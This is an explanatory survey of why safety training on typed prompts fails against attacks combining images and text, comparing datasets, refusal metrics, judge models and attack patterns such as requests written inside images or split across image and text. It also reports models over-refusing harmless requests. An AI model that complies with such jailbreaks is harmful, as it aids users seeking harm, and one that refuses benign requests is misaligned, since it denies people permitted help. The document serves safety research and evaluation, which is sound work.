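# Why safety training on text and text-to-image prompts misses attacks that combine images and text, and how mixed-modal refusal data tries to close the gap

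## How multimodal models learn to refuse, and what the training examples cover

Multimodal models are AI systems that handle images as well as text. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A unified model can understand and produce both. Developers teach these models to refuse harmful requests through safety fine-tuning, which is further training on harmful requests paired with refusals or other safe answers. These requests have traditionally been typed text for chatbots and typed descriptions of images for image generators. Neither kind of example contains a mixed-modal prompt, a single request that combines text with at least one image.

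An image and a text can together carry a harmful meaning that neither has alone. "How do I make this?" is harmless when asked about a photograph of a cake but dangerous when asked about a photograph of a bomb. If a model learned to refuse from typed requests, whether it refuses the question about the bomb depends partly on how it processes the photograph.

### Two designs

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented as a long list of numbers. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to extend such a model to images. An image encoder, a network already trained on many images, turns the image into numerical features. A connector, often called a projector, converts those features into image tokens, which are lists of the same length as those for text.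 The language model then reads the image and text tokens as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family of vision-language models is a recent example. Its connector is a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image features into a single token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the developers first trained this connector on about 67 billion tokens while keeping the encoder and the language model unchanged. They then trained all three parts together, using roughly a trillion tokens in the first stage of joint training.

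Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that the language model has usually been through safety training before anyone attaches the image encoder, so it learned to refuse from text alone. Not every current model is built in that order. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the newer Qwen3.5 as a model that learned natively from mixed sequences of text, image and video tokens, rather than a text-only system with vision added later. This doesn't show how much of its refusal training involved pictures, which is a separate choice.

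*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts unified models, which can also produce images, into roughly three types. The first type represents images as tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predicts them one after another, like words. The second uses a single network for text and images but produces images by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In the third, the most loosely connected, a vision-language model reads the request and passes its internal states to a separate diffusion model, which produces the image. Teaching the vision-language model to refuse does not necessarily change what that diffusion model can produce.

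Even more tightly integrated designs keep some separation. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) presents a unified model with no pretrained image encoder. A thin layer turns each 32-by-32-pixel patch directly into a token, and text and image tokens share one sequence. But at every layer, the weights that process incoming text and images are separate from those that generate pictures, and the two streams meet only in a shared attention step. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors, one for predicting the next word and one for recovering a clean image from a noisy one. Neither error measures harm, so the model has to learn refusal from the training examples.

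### What a safety example looks like

In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a request with a target answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the target more probable. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, write the objective for models that reason before they answer; without the reasoning step it becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

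Here $x$ is a request from the training distribution $\rho$, $y$ is a target answer from the source $q$, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to that answer. The model learns to imitate $q$, including when to refuse.

Preference training uses two answers per request and a label marking the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these comparisons to train a scoring model, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the chatbot to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It uses a frozen copy of the original model as a reference to keep the new model from drifting too far from it.

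One text example is a request for an advertisement that persuades children to eat laundry detergent. The supervised version pairs the request with a short refusal. The preference version adds a finished advertisement and marks it as worse than the refusal.

The input of a text-to-image example looks much the same. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) built a small training set for Janus-Pro, an openly available unified model, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The target was a written refusal if the description mentioned feet, and otherwise an affirmative reply, after which image generation starts. The training set also included deliberate misspellings so that the model would not just memorise one word.

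Commercial products often refuse image requests without writing a refusal. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) distinguish model-level refusal, where the model writes that it declines, from system-level refusal, where the service returns an error or nothing. For image requests to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, they saw only system-level refusals, which they suspect come from extra filters around the image generator. A block by such a filter protects users just as well, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned to refuse.

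### The grid of request types

Lee and colleagues describe a task by the number of images and texts in its input and the number of each in its output. These four counts give a simple way to classify safety data.

When the input has no image, the training examples are typed requests. For image input with text output, *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) compares three training sets. VLGuard, a supervised set that Zong and colleagues built, pairs images with instructions and covers both harmful images and harmless images with harmful instructions. SPA-VL contains preference data. MIS contains requests with several images, and its target answers explain the reasoning so that the model doesn't just give a blunt refusal.

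| Input | Output | Safety data that fills the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | Ordinary chatbot refusal data |
| Text | Image | Text-to-image refusal data, as in the Janus-Pro experiment |
| One image and text | Text | VLGuard (supervised), SPA-VL (preference) |
| One image and text | Image | None of these sets |
| Several images and text | Text | MIS |
| Several images and text | Image | None of these sets |

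Safety benchmarks have had similar gaps. Lee and colleagues checked six earlier benchmarks and found that one covered editing a given image, one covered editing over several turns, and none covered combining several images into a new one. So a developer whose training data had no examples of combining images would also have had little evidence of whether that gap mattered.

An empty cell doesn't mean the model fails on those prompts, though. The objective above averages only over $\rho$, so if $\rho$ contains no mixed-modal prompts, the loss is the same whether the model refuses such a prompt or answers it. But the model processes image and word tokens in the same sequence with the same weights, so training it to refuse typed requests could easily change how it responds to pictures too. Researchers have tested directly whether refusal training generalises in this way.

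Even when training examples fill a cell of the grid, the model may still answer some requests of that form. Before the refusal training, Aerni and colleagues taught Janus-Pro to connect pictures of feet with a very rare expression, "secondary balance units". After the refusal training, the model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the rare expression, although both kinds of request belong to the text-to-image cell. The researchers planted this gap on purpose, refusal rates varied a lot between training runs, and real training data may or may not contain many such expressions. Still, the grid records which forms of request the examples take and shows little about how many ways of asking they cover.

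### Two rates that only work together

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with instead of refusing or answering safely. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and lower is better for both rates.

Used alone, either the attack success rate or the over-refusal rate can make a useless or dangerous model look perfect. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%, and a model that answers every request has the opposite scores.

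Yousaf and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-CoT, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning, on VLGuard. Average attack success over two benchmarks fell from 58.1% to 0.5%, but over-refusal, the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, rose from 30.7% to 93.2%. (The paper's text gives 97.4% for the last figure, but the two benchmark results behind it, 99.8% and 86.7%, support the lower number.) Scores on ordinary ability tests barely changed, with average accuracy across five sets of questions about images falling from 61.5% to 60.3%.

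The over-refusal rate also depends heavily on which harmless requests are used to measure it. Most everyday questions give a model no reason to refuse, so the informative ones are boundary-safe prompts, which are harmless but contain a word or picture that looks dangerous out of context. Zong and colleagues give the example of XSTest, a text benchmark on which a model should refuse to explain how to shoot a person but should explain how to shoot a photo.

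A model can have both a low attack success rate and a low over-refusal rate without being safe, if it isn't capable enough to produce harmful outputs. Lee and colleagues score a refusal as 0, a harmless output as 1 and harmful outputs as 2 or 3. On requests in their image-to-text category, the small unified model Show-o had an attack success rate of 0.0% and an average score of 1.00. Since none of its outputs were harmful, that average means Show-o almost never refused. A model like that would also have a low over-refusal rate, so a comparison of safety needs some measure of ability alongside the two rates.

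### Who decides what counts as a refusal

Measuring both rates requires a person or an automated method to classify the responses. The cheapest method looks for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a typical version, which counts a response as a successful attack if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, has at least ten characters and is not an error message from the provider. The rule is free and always classifies the same response the same way. The study applied it to about 215,000 responses.

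The rule mistakes some refusals for compliance and some compliance for refusals. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) give the detergent advertisement as an example of the first error. The model responded by warning parents that detergent can kill, but the rule scored this as a successful attack because the warning contained no stock refusal phrase. The second error occurs when a response apologises and then complies. On harmless requests, the first error lowers the measured over-refusal rate and the second raises it.

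Many studies now use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Such judges can recognise a refusal in any wording, but they easily mistake answers that merely sound compliant for successful attacks. In another case from Davis and colleagues, the request concerned secretly mining cryptocurrency on hacked devices, and the judge counted the response as a success even though it explained how to investigate a compromised wallet. Changing the judge model while keeping its instructions fixed moved the reported success rate of a single attack from 6% to 88%. Davis and colleagues narrowed that spread to 12 points by having a model infer, from the response alone, what request it would answer, and then comparing the inferred request with the real one and some decoys. However, their method misses some real successes.

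The procedure matters even when the judge model stays the same. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six evaluators against human labels and gave the same underlying model to the five that needed one. The best, JADES, breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks on one dataset and 3.9% on the other. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, did much worse on the dataset without outright refusals: about 35 of every 100 responses it called successful were failures according to people. (One of the two datasets came from the developers of JADES, but JADES led on both.)

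An automatic evaluator's errors distort attack success rates most, proportionally, when the true rate is low. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its evaluator agreed with people on 89% of 600 examples, flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those error rates held everywhere, a true attack success rate of 50% would appear as 39%, and a true rate of 1% would appear as about 3%. Differences of a percentage point or two between well-defended models probably aren't meaningful.

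Human ratings are the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and raters sometimes disagree. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters gave the same verdict on 89.0% of responses when asked whether a response gave meaningful help with the harmful request, so some apparent mistakes by judge models are borderline cases.

Responses to mixed-modal prompts are harder to evaluate than responses to text prompts. Mu's evaluators all take a written question and a written response. A judge given only "How do I make this?" cannot assess whether the answer was harmful, so it also needs the picture or a written statement of what the attacker wanted. Lee and colleagues used three judge models that accept images, and the judges' averaged scores had a correlation of 0.962 with those of three human annotators. The judges evidently rank responses much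 as people do, although the correlation would be just as high if they were uniformly harsher or more lenient.

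## Does safety training on text carry over to images?

Safety training on text partly carries over to images, but researchers disagree about how much. A vision-language model can fail on a harmful request that includes a picture for two different reasons, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

One reason is forgetting. Visual training weakened the original language model's ability to refuse, so the finished model also answers more harmful text-only requests. The other reason is missing coverage. The model still refuses typed requests, but its safety training contained nothing like a mixed-modal prompt, and what it learned from text doesn't generalize to such prompts. Researchers can detect forgetting by comparing how a vision-language model and its original language model respond to the same typed prompts. They can detect missing coverage by giving one model the same harmful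 request twice, once as text and once in a form that relies on an image.

### Forgetting during visual training

In 2024, Zong and colleagues tested whether visual training makes a language model forget its safety training, using models that are now several generations old. They gave the same text prompts, without images, to the language model Vicuna-7B and to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model built on it. On the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest, the attack success rate was 9.5% for Vicuna and 26.5% for LLaVA. LLaVA also answered more of the harmless XSTest prompts, 91.2% against 74.0%, so visual training had made the model more willing to answer in general.

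Harmful text in LLaVA's visual training data was an obvious possible cause. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, flagged 247 examples, ranging from explicit sexual text to jailbreak prompts. After the researchers removed these examples and retrained LLaVA, its attack success rate was still 22.5%, so the cleaning reversed only 4 points of the 17-point increase.

Cleaning helped more in some other versions. With LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices instead of all the weights, cleaning lowered the rate from 31.0% to 21.5%. For the larger 13B models, the XSTest rate rose from 5.5% to 10.0% and fell to 6.5% after cleaning, but these differences amount to only a few prompts. On a simple text attack, which gives a clearer signal, the rate rose from 49.8% to 74.2%, and cleaning lowered it only to 63.5%.

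Llama Guard misses some harmful text, so the filter may not have been strict enough. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered both the text and the images in LLaVA's training data before using them to turn LLaMA-2-Chat 7B into a vision-language model. The average attack success rate on typed prompts still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. It climbed as training went on, while the model's other language abilities barely changed. The original model was very cautious and refused 68.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest. After visual training, it refused 19.6%.

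*Follow the Gradient* (2026), a study of text models, offers a possible explanation for why harmless data can weaken refusals. It reports that the training examples responsible often look benign, and that examples with very different content can push a model's weights in a similar direction. Direct responses are among the suspected causes. Selecting data by its effect on the weights worked better than having a language model read and judge the examples. Visual training data contain many direct answers to questions about pictures, so they could well weaken refusals in the same way, although the study did not test vision-language models.

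Lee, Kim and colleagues also looked for where in the model the change happens. Earlier work on language models had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognising harmful requests. In those layers, the cosine similarity between the activations of the original model and the vision-language model fell to about 0.5, where 1 means they point the same way. When the researchers repeated the visual training with these layers frozen, the model lost less of its safety. Freezing layers 15 to 31, which had changed even more, didn't prevent the decline.

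However, freezing the safety layers helped mostly on typed prompts and only modestly on prompts with images. If forgetting were the whole problem, protecting the old refusals should have helped with both. The original model seems to have had little ability to refuse harmful images even before visual training.

### Requests that the safety data never covered

Zong and colleagues tested the effect of missing coverage more directly. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on either a text-only safety dataset or their own image-text dataset, VLGuard, and added the same 5,000 ordinary training examples in both cases. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The typographic prompts in the last column have the harmful request written inside the image.

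| Safety data | Typed requests | Typed requests with a text attack | Harmless picture, harmful text | Harmful picture | Typographic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45 | 78.27 | 87.46 | 72.62 | 90.40 |
| Text only | 0.00 | 8.90 | 85.13 | 56.57 | 87.00 |
| Image and text | 0.00 | 13.08 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The text-only data worked very well on text, slightly better than VLGuard against the text attack. But it lowered the success of typographic prompts by just 3.4 points, while VLGuard eliminated their success entirely. A typographic prompt can contain the same words as a typed one, so a model that reads the image correctly receives the same request. Learning to refuse typed requests evidently did little to make the model refuse the same kind of request in an image.

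The column for harmless pictures with harmful text is more surprising. The harm is in the typed instruction, where text-only training should help, yet attack success fell by only about two points. Perhaps the text training doesn't carry over to prompts with any picture attached, or the two datasets may cover different harms. VLGuard's test prompts include categories such as privacy and deception, and its training prompts come from the same sources, which gives it an advantage in the two middle columns. That advantage doesn't explain the typographic result, because those prompts come from a separate benchmark, FigStep.

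Lee, Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison using preference training. Their starting model, Tulu-2-VL, had an average attack success rate of 95.4% on prompts with images. Text-only preference data lowered it to 90.8%, and the image-text set SPA-VL lowered it to 14.0%.

I would normally read a gap that wide as strong evidence for missing coverage, but the text-only data were also weak on text.

 

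Training on the text-only data lowered attack success on typed prompts from 64.7% to 40.9%, while training on SPA-VL, whose examples all contain images, lowered it to 19.5%. Some of the difference on image prompts may therefore come from SPA-VL being the more effective dataset overall. SPA-VL also raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 14.4% to 42.0%, while the text-only data raised them to 18.8%.

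Safety training on image-text data may not carry over well to text either. When the same team mixed VLGuard into the visual training of LLaMA-2-Chat, attack success fell to 3.1% on prompts with images but stayed at 44.8% on text-only ones. But after Zong and colleagues mixed VLGuard into training, their LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 4.0% of XSTest's harmful text prompts. Transfer from image-text data to text therefore seems to vary with the model and the test.

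Whether safety training carries over also depends on what the user asks the model to do with the image. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary questions about images with grounding requests, which ask a model to locate something in an image. Before additional safety training, the model refused 78.0% of the harmful questions but only 9.7% of the matching grounding requests. Both kinds of prompt combine an image with typed text, so refusal rates can differ widely even among mixed-modal prompts.

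### The case for training on text alone

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024). They start from the premise that the same language model processes both words and pictures and writes the answer. If training makes that model avoid harmful answers, it might not matter whether a request arrives as words or as a picture.

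Their method, textual unlearning, uses typed prompts only and changes only the language model's weights. It minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L = -0.5\,L_{\text{harm}} + L_{\text{refusal}} + L_{\text{utility}}.$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's error in predicting a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. Because this term has a minus sign, training increases the error, which makes the harmful answer less probable. $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the error in predicting a refusal to the same prompt, and training reduces it as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. $L_{\text{utility}}$ measures how much the model's answers to normal prompts differ from the original model's.

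The first term might make the method transfer better. If an unfamiliar picture keeps a model from recognising a prompt as harmful, ordinary supervised fine-tuning does nothing to discourage the model from continuing a harmful answer it has begun. Unlearning also penalises the harmful answer itself, which is text whether or not the prompt includes an image. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example in which the unlearned model starts a harmful answer and switches to a refusal midway.

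They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on two sets of image-text attacks, Jailbreak in Pieces and a subset of JailBreakV-28K. These are the attack success rates in percent according to Llama Guard, along with the training time.

| Method | Safety data | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV subset | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Unlearning | Text | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
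| Unlearning | Image-text (FigStep) | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Supervised | Image-text (FigStep) | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Supervised | Image-text (JailBreakV) | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

Textual unlearning matched or beat every form of image-text training here and took about a sixth of the time. The pattern was the same on LLaVA-1.6. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the training data matters much more than whether the data contain images, and they recommend building broad text datasets instead of collecting image-text pairs.

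The table supports the point about range better than the point about images. FigStep is a small dataset of only typographic prompts, so it represents image-text data poorly. The more varied JailBreakV data did almost as well as textual unlearning, even with the simpler supervised method. The experiment didn't test unlearning on varied image-text data or supervised training on text alone, so it can't separate the effect of the data's form from the effects of its variety and the training method.

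This also reduces the conflict with Zong and colleagues. They combined text-only data with supervised fine-tuning, which Chakraborty and colleagues left out. Quite possibly, supervised training on text transfers poorly to images while unlearning on text transfers well.

It is also unclear how much usefulness the model lost through unlearning. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about images was 68.5%, compared with 68.2% before. But LLaVA-CoT's accuracy also held up after training on VLGuard, even though its over-refusal rate rose sharply, and the unlearned model's usefulness tests included no boundary-safe prompts with images.

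### Text leakage

The VLSBench paper, which introduces a safety benchmark for vision-language models, argues that text-only training looks effective partly because of text leakage, a flaw in which the text of an image-text pair reveals the harm shown in the image. A model can refuse such a prompt without using the image, so testing on such pairs gives little evidence about whether refusal carries over to images.

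*SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the argument with two text requests that accompany a picture of a bomb. One is about using the pictured product to rob a bank, and the other is only about how to make the product. Text-only training can handle the first request, because the criminal purpose is in the words, but not the second.

The labels that Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use in *ContraSafe-VL*, an image-text safety dataset, make it easy to write this down. Let $\ell(m,q)$ be 1 if the image $m$ and text $q$ together make an unsafe request, and 0 if they make a safe one. Writing $\ell(\varnothing,q)$ for the verdict on the text by itself, a pair with a harmful image has text leakage when

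$$\ell(m,q)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad \ell(\varnothing,q)=1.$$

A pair without leakage has $\ell(m,q)=1$ but $\ell(\varnothing,q)=0$. The request is still harmful, and the text no longer shows it.

Removing leakage takes a rewrite and a check. Lu and colleagues have a language model rewrite each typed request, replacing the harmful phrase with a neutral reference to a product or an activity so that the image has to supply the missing meaning. Wu and colleagues have a model check each text without its image and discard any that already shows a clear risk. The model then judges the remaining texts together with their images and keeps only the pairs that are unsafe in combination. The check matters because a rewrite can remove the name of a dangerous object but leave the user's harmful purpose in the text.

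The phrasing of a request can reveal its purpose even when each word is innocuous, so deleting suspicious words would not be enough to hide it. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 198 photographs with one harmless and one harmful prompt. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the prompts apart. With a blank grey image in place of the photograph, the probe scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 on the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 words associated with danger.

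Judging by the examples from Jailbreak in Pieces that Chakraborty and colleagues print, leakage explains only part of the success of textual unlearning. One example leaks because its text mentions avoiding detection. Another asks only how to make the objects in the picture, and the unlearned model still refused it.

VLSBench compares text-only with image-text fine-tuning on two models, using prompts built to avoid leakage. On LLaVA-7B, 13.99% of answers were safe after text-only training and 21.26% after image-text training. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures were 67.42% and 78.39%. Image-text training did better on both models, which supports the paper's argument.

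But Qwen2-VL-7B gave only 13.77% safe answers before this training. Text-only data raised that by 53.65 points and image-text data by 64.62, so text-only data produced 83% of the gain from image-text data, even though the text of the prompts was supposed to reveal nothing. Image-text training still left about a third fewer unsafe answers than text-only training, 21.61% compared with 32.58%. On LLaVA-7B, more than three quarters of the answers were unsafe whichever training data the developers used.

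One explanation for the Qwen2-VL result is that the safety training on text transferred to images. If a model represents a picture of a bomb much as it represents the word, learning to refuse requests about the word could extend to the picture. The other explanation is that the training made the model more cautious about everything, in which case it would also refuse more harmless requests. To tell which is right, we would need to know how often the model refuses harmless prompts of the same form.

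### Evidence from newer models

Later studies mostly measure the remaining gap between text and images and don't repeat the comparison of training data. *Text2VLM* (2025) converts text-only safety datasets into prompts with images and finds that LLaVA and VILA models refuse these less often than the original text prompts, especially on medical topics. On the other datasets, the models already did badly with text prompts, so their performance had less room to drop.

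Lu and colleagues extended the test to video. Attacks on Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded 6.1% of the time with typed requests. The rate was 20.2% when a generated video showed the harm and the text referred to it neutrally, and 40.7% when the video displayed the harmful phrase as written words. Combining the generated scene with the written phrase raised the rate to 71.1%.

The smaller Qwen2-VL-2B was slightly safer with generated scenes than with typed requests, at 15.6% against 18.2%. Lu and colleagues found that models often misunderstood the videos and gave safe answers by accident, so this result probably doesn't mean that its refusals transferred better. The researchers expect these attacks to become more dangerous as models get better at interpreting video.

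In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report results for more recent models on HoliSafe, a benchmark that sorts prompts by where the harm is. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, without any added defence.

| Model | Harmful text and image | Harmful text only | Harmful image only | Harmful only in combination |
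|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.1 | 33.3 | 92.5 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.3 | 52.2 | 96.7 | 82.2 |
| InternVL2-8B | 40.9 | 52.7 | 92.2 | 79.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.7 | 79.6 | 99.8 | 91.1 |

All four models did worse when the text was harmless. Forgetting doesn't easily explain this, because it should also weaken refusals of harmful text. In a separate pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B answered safely 98.3% of the time when the harm was in the text and 53.3% when the model had to get it from the image. Rates close to 100% may partly reflect how strictly the benchmark judges answers to innocent questions about harmful pictures, so the differences between columns are more informative than the exact levels.

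Scores on VLSBench need the same caution. Wu and colleagues report 80.05% safe answers for Qwen2-VL-7B before they trained it, while the benchmark's developers reported 13.77%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, Wu and colleagues report 95.27%, while the unsafe rate from Xiao and colleagues implies 65.91%. The studies probably judge answers differently. For instance, one might count a bland reply that overlooks the danger as safe, while another might require a refusal or a warning. Comparing an untrained model's score from one study with a trained model's score from another could therefore make almost any training method look successful.

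When newer models respond unsafely to an image, they have usually detected the danger in it. Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 63% of them, the model responded to the risky part of the image, sometimes naming the weapon in the picture, and then helped without raising any concern. In the other 37%, it seemed to miss the risky part.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in the model's activations. They built groups of four prompts by pairing each of two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with a request to describe the scene and a request to act on it. Only acting on the hazardous scene was unsafe, so a rule that used just the image or just the text could pick out the unsafe prompt in at most half of the groups. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations ranked the unsafe prompt first in 95.8% of groups, so the activations contained the information needed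 to refuse. But a probe given activations from the image and text processed separately reached 93.0%, so the result doesn't show that the model itself had combined them.

If the information is present but doesn't trigger a refusal, strengthening the link between that information and refusal may help even without new image data. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions computed from text alone also increase refusals of harmful image prompts in Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5, though they sometimes cause the models to refuse safe prompts too.

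## Attack patterns that combine images and text

Strengthening the link between danger and refusal helps only if the model recognises the danger. How hard the danger is to recognise depends on where the harmful meaning is in the prompt. It may be in text written inside the image, in a picture that replaces a word, in what the image shows, or only in the combination of image and text. It may also be spread over several images or turns.

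These patterns differ in what a safety check finds when it examines the text or the image alone. For example, Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card* describes a 4-billion-parameter model that takes in an image and returns a safety label for each policy, while classifiers such as Llama Guard check text. A chatbot's own refusals can also behave like separate checks if it learned in training to react to dangerous words or dangerous pictures rather than to the request they form together.

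Suppose a model should refuse to help people steal a colleague's lunch. A typed request for help stealing Priya's lunch from the office fridge is easy to recognise. The table shows how the same aim could appear in each attack pattern.

| Where the harm sits | Example | Text alone | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written inside the image | A photo of a note with the request on it, plus "Please answer this" | A neutral instruction | A page of handwriting |
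| In a picture that replaces a word | "How can I sneak this out of the office?" plus a photo of Priya's lunch box | A question with its object missing | An ordinary lunch box |
| Shown in the image | A photo of a man slipping Priya's lunch into his bag, plus "How could he do this better?" | A neutral question | A theft |
| Only in the combination | A photo of the fridge, plus "Make a label saying 'Tom' to cover the one on the left" | A request for a label | Lunch boxes, the left one marked "Priya" |
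| Spread over images or turns | A photo of the fridge, then one of Priya's calendar, each with a harmless question | Harmless questions | Harmless pictures |

The same patterns can occur when the user asks for an edited picture instead of a written answer. Attackers can also optimise an image's pixels to make a model more likely to comply, but that kind of attack doesn't depend on what the image means to a person.

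### Requests written inside the image

In a typographic prompt, the harmful request is written in the image, so a text check covers only the typed part, which can be bland. An image check for violent or sexual scenes detects only a page of writing. Modern vision-language models can read the request well, but they may still not refuse it. Text-only safety data can't include this pattern, and a collection of photographs of dangerous things probably wouldn't include it either.

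Yousaf and colleagues tested whether a warning could make up for the missing training. Before each prompt, they added a short statement that the prompt was harmful and an instruction to refuse it. On LLaVA-CoT, this cut attack success from 55.6% to 0% for typed requests, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the request was in the image.

This test favored the warning because the instruction gave away the right answer, yet the model still complied with about half of the requests shown in images. The typed requests came without an image, and LLaVA-CoT then runs without its multimodal thinking mode, according to a footnote in the paper. Some of the difference could therefore come from the change of mode rather than the position of the words.

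With the warning in place, the gap in attack success between typed and pictured requests was smaller on two other models. It was about 14 points on R1-OneVision (25.3% typed, 39.2% pictured) and 19 points on MiMo-VL-7B-RL (2.0% typed, 21.0% pictured), compared with 51.5 points on LLaVA-CoT. Pictured requests seem to succeed more often, but the LLaVA-CoT result may well overstate the usual gap.

Yousaf and colleagues also tried five other instructions on 100 typographic prompts. One told the model to treat words in an image as if the user had typed them. Another told it to transcribe the words, state the full request and decide whether it could help someone cause harm. The best result for LLaVA-CoT was 25.2%, about half the rate with the original warning, so the wording of that warning was part of the problem. The best result for R1-OneVision was 22.9%. No single instruction worked reliably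 on both models.

### A picture in place of a word

An image synonym is a picture that replaces a word in a prompt. The text check receives a sentence with a gap or a vague word such as "this", and the image check receives a picture of an object that may be ordinary. To recognise the request, the model has to identify the object and put its name back into the sentence.

Text-only safety data contains no prompts in which an image replaces a word. It is still a convenient source for such prompts, because the harmful sentences already exist and only one word in each has to be swapped for an image. OpenAI used this kind of substitution when it prepared refusal data for GPT-4V.

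An image synonym is less precise than a typographic prompt. A photograph of a crowd could mean "people", "a concert" or "a protest", and the request may be harmful under only one reading. The pattern also overlaps with others in the table. "How do I make this?" with a picture of a bomb is also a harmful image with neutral text, but if the picture shows a lunch box, neither the image nor the text looks harmful.

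### A harmful image with neutral text

Here the image check has a good chance of detecting a problem, while the text check finds nothing. Blocking every alarming picture would also block people who ask about such pictures for history homework, news reporting or their own safety, so the decision still depends on the question.

Current models handle that distinction badly in both directions. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) found with *VLSU*, a benchmark from Apple, that models tended to misclassify acceptable pairs, such as educational questions about disturbing historical pictures, when either part was unsafe by itself.

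Palaskar and colleagues also sorted earlier datasets by whether the image, the text and the two together were unsafe. By their count, every unsafe pair in VLGuard has text that is already unsafe, so a model could learn to refuse these pairs from the text alone. VLSBench was the only dataset in their comparison devoted to harmful images with safe text.

Text leakage probably explains much of this shortage. Someone writing a harmful question about a picture of a weapon will naturally mention the harmful purpose. Writing a neutral question takes extra work, and the result may be so neutral that people disagree about whether the image and question together are harmful.

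This sorting involves judgement. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), which introduces the SIUO benchmark, lists MM-SafetyBench among the datasets with safe text and unsafe images, while Palaskar and colleagues list both its text and its images as unsafe. Whether a pattern counts as rare therefore depends partly on how strictly one judges the text.

### Harmless parts that are harmful together

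The hardest pattern for separate checks is the joint case, in which a judge calls the text safe and the image safe but the pair unsafe. In the notation used for text leakage, with $\ell(m,\varnothing)$ for the verdict on the image by itself, the joint case is

$$\ell(m,\varnothing)=0,\qquad \ell(\varnothing,q)=0,\qquad \ell(m,q)=1.$$

Palaskar and colleagues write this as S-S-U, for safe image, safe text and unsafe pair.

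Tom's label for the fridge is a joint case. If the photograph instead showed Tom's own jars, and the label on the left were an old one of his, the request would be fine. The text is the same and both photographs are harmless, so a system that receives only the two separate verdicts gets $(0,0)$ both times. Any rule it applies must allow both requests or block both, so it gets one of them wrong. Making either check stricter doesn't solve this, because the system still lacks information about how the text and image relate.

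#### How SIUO built its joint cases

SIUO shows why safety data rarely contain this pattern. It defines a safe image as one with no violence, pornography, discrimination or other explicitly harmful content, and no adversarial manipulation. Safe text must avoid similar content and must not explicitly encourage illegal or dangerous behaviour. These definitions are fairly loose, with "safe" meaning "not significantly harmful".

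People wrote 167 of the cases. They either imagined a risky situation and searched for a picture to fit it, or started from an everyday picture on social media and wrote text that would make the combination harmful. In one case, the user sends a view of the ground from a rooftop and asks for encouragement to explore new worlds. Together, the picture and the request can suggest that the user is thinking of suicide.

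The team then tried to produce more cases with GPT-4o, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o looked at a picture, imagined something unsafe that could happen, and wrote a harmless-looking question that might lead to it.
2. It revised the question. It removed information that the picture already showed, so that the text wouldn't give away the harm, and added anything a reader needed to see the danger in the pair.
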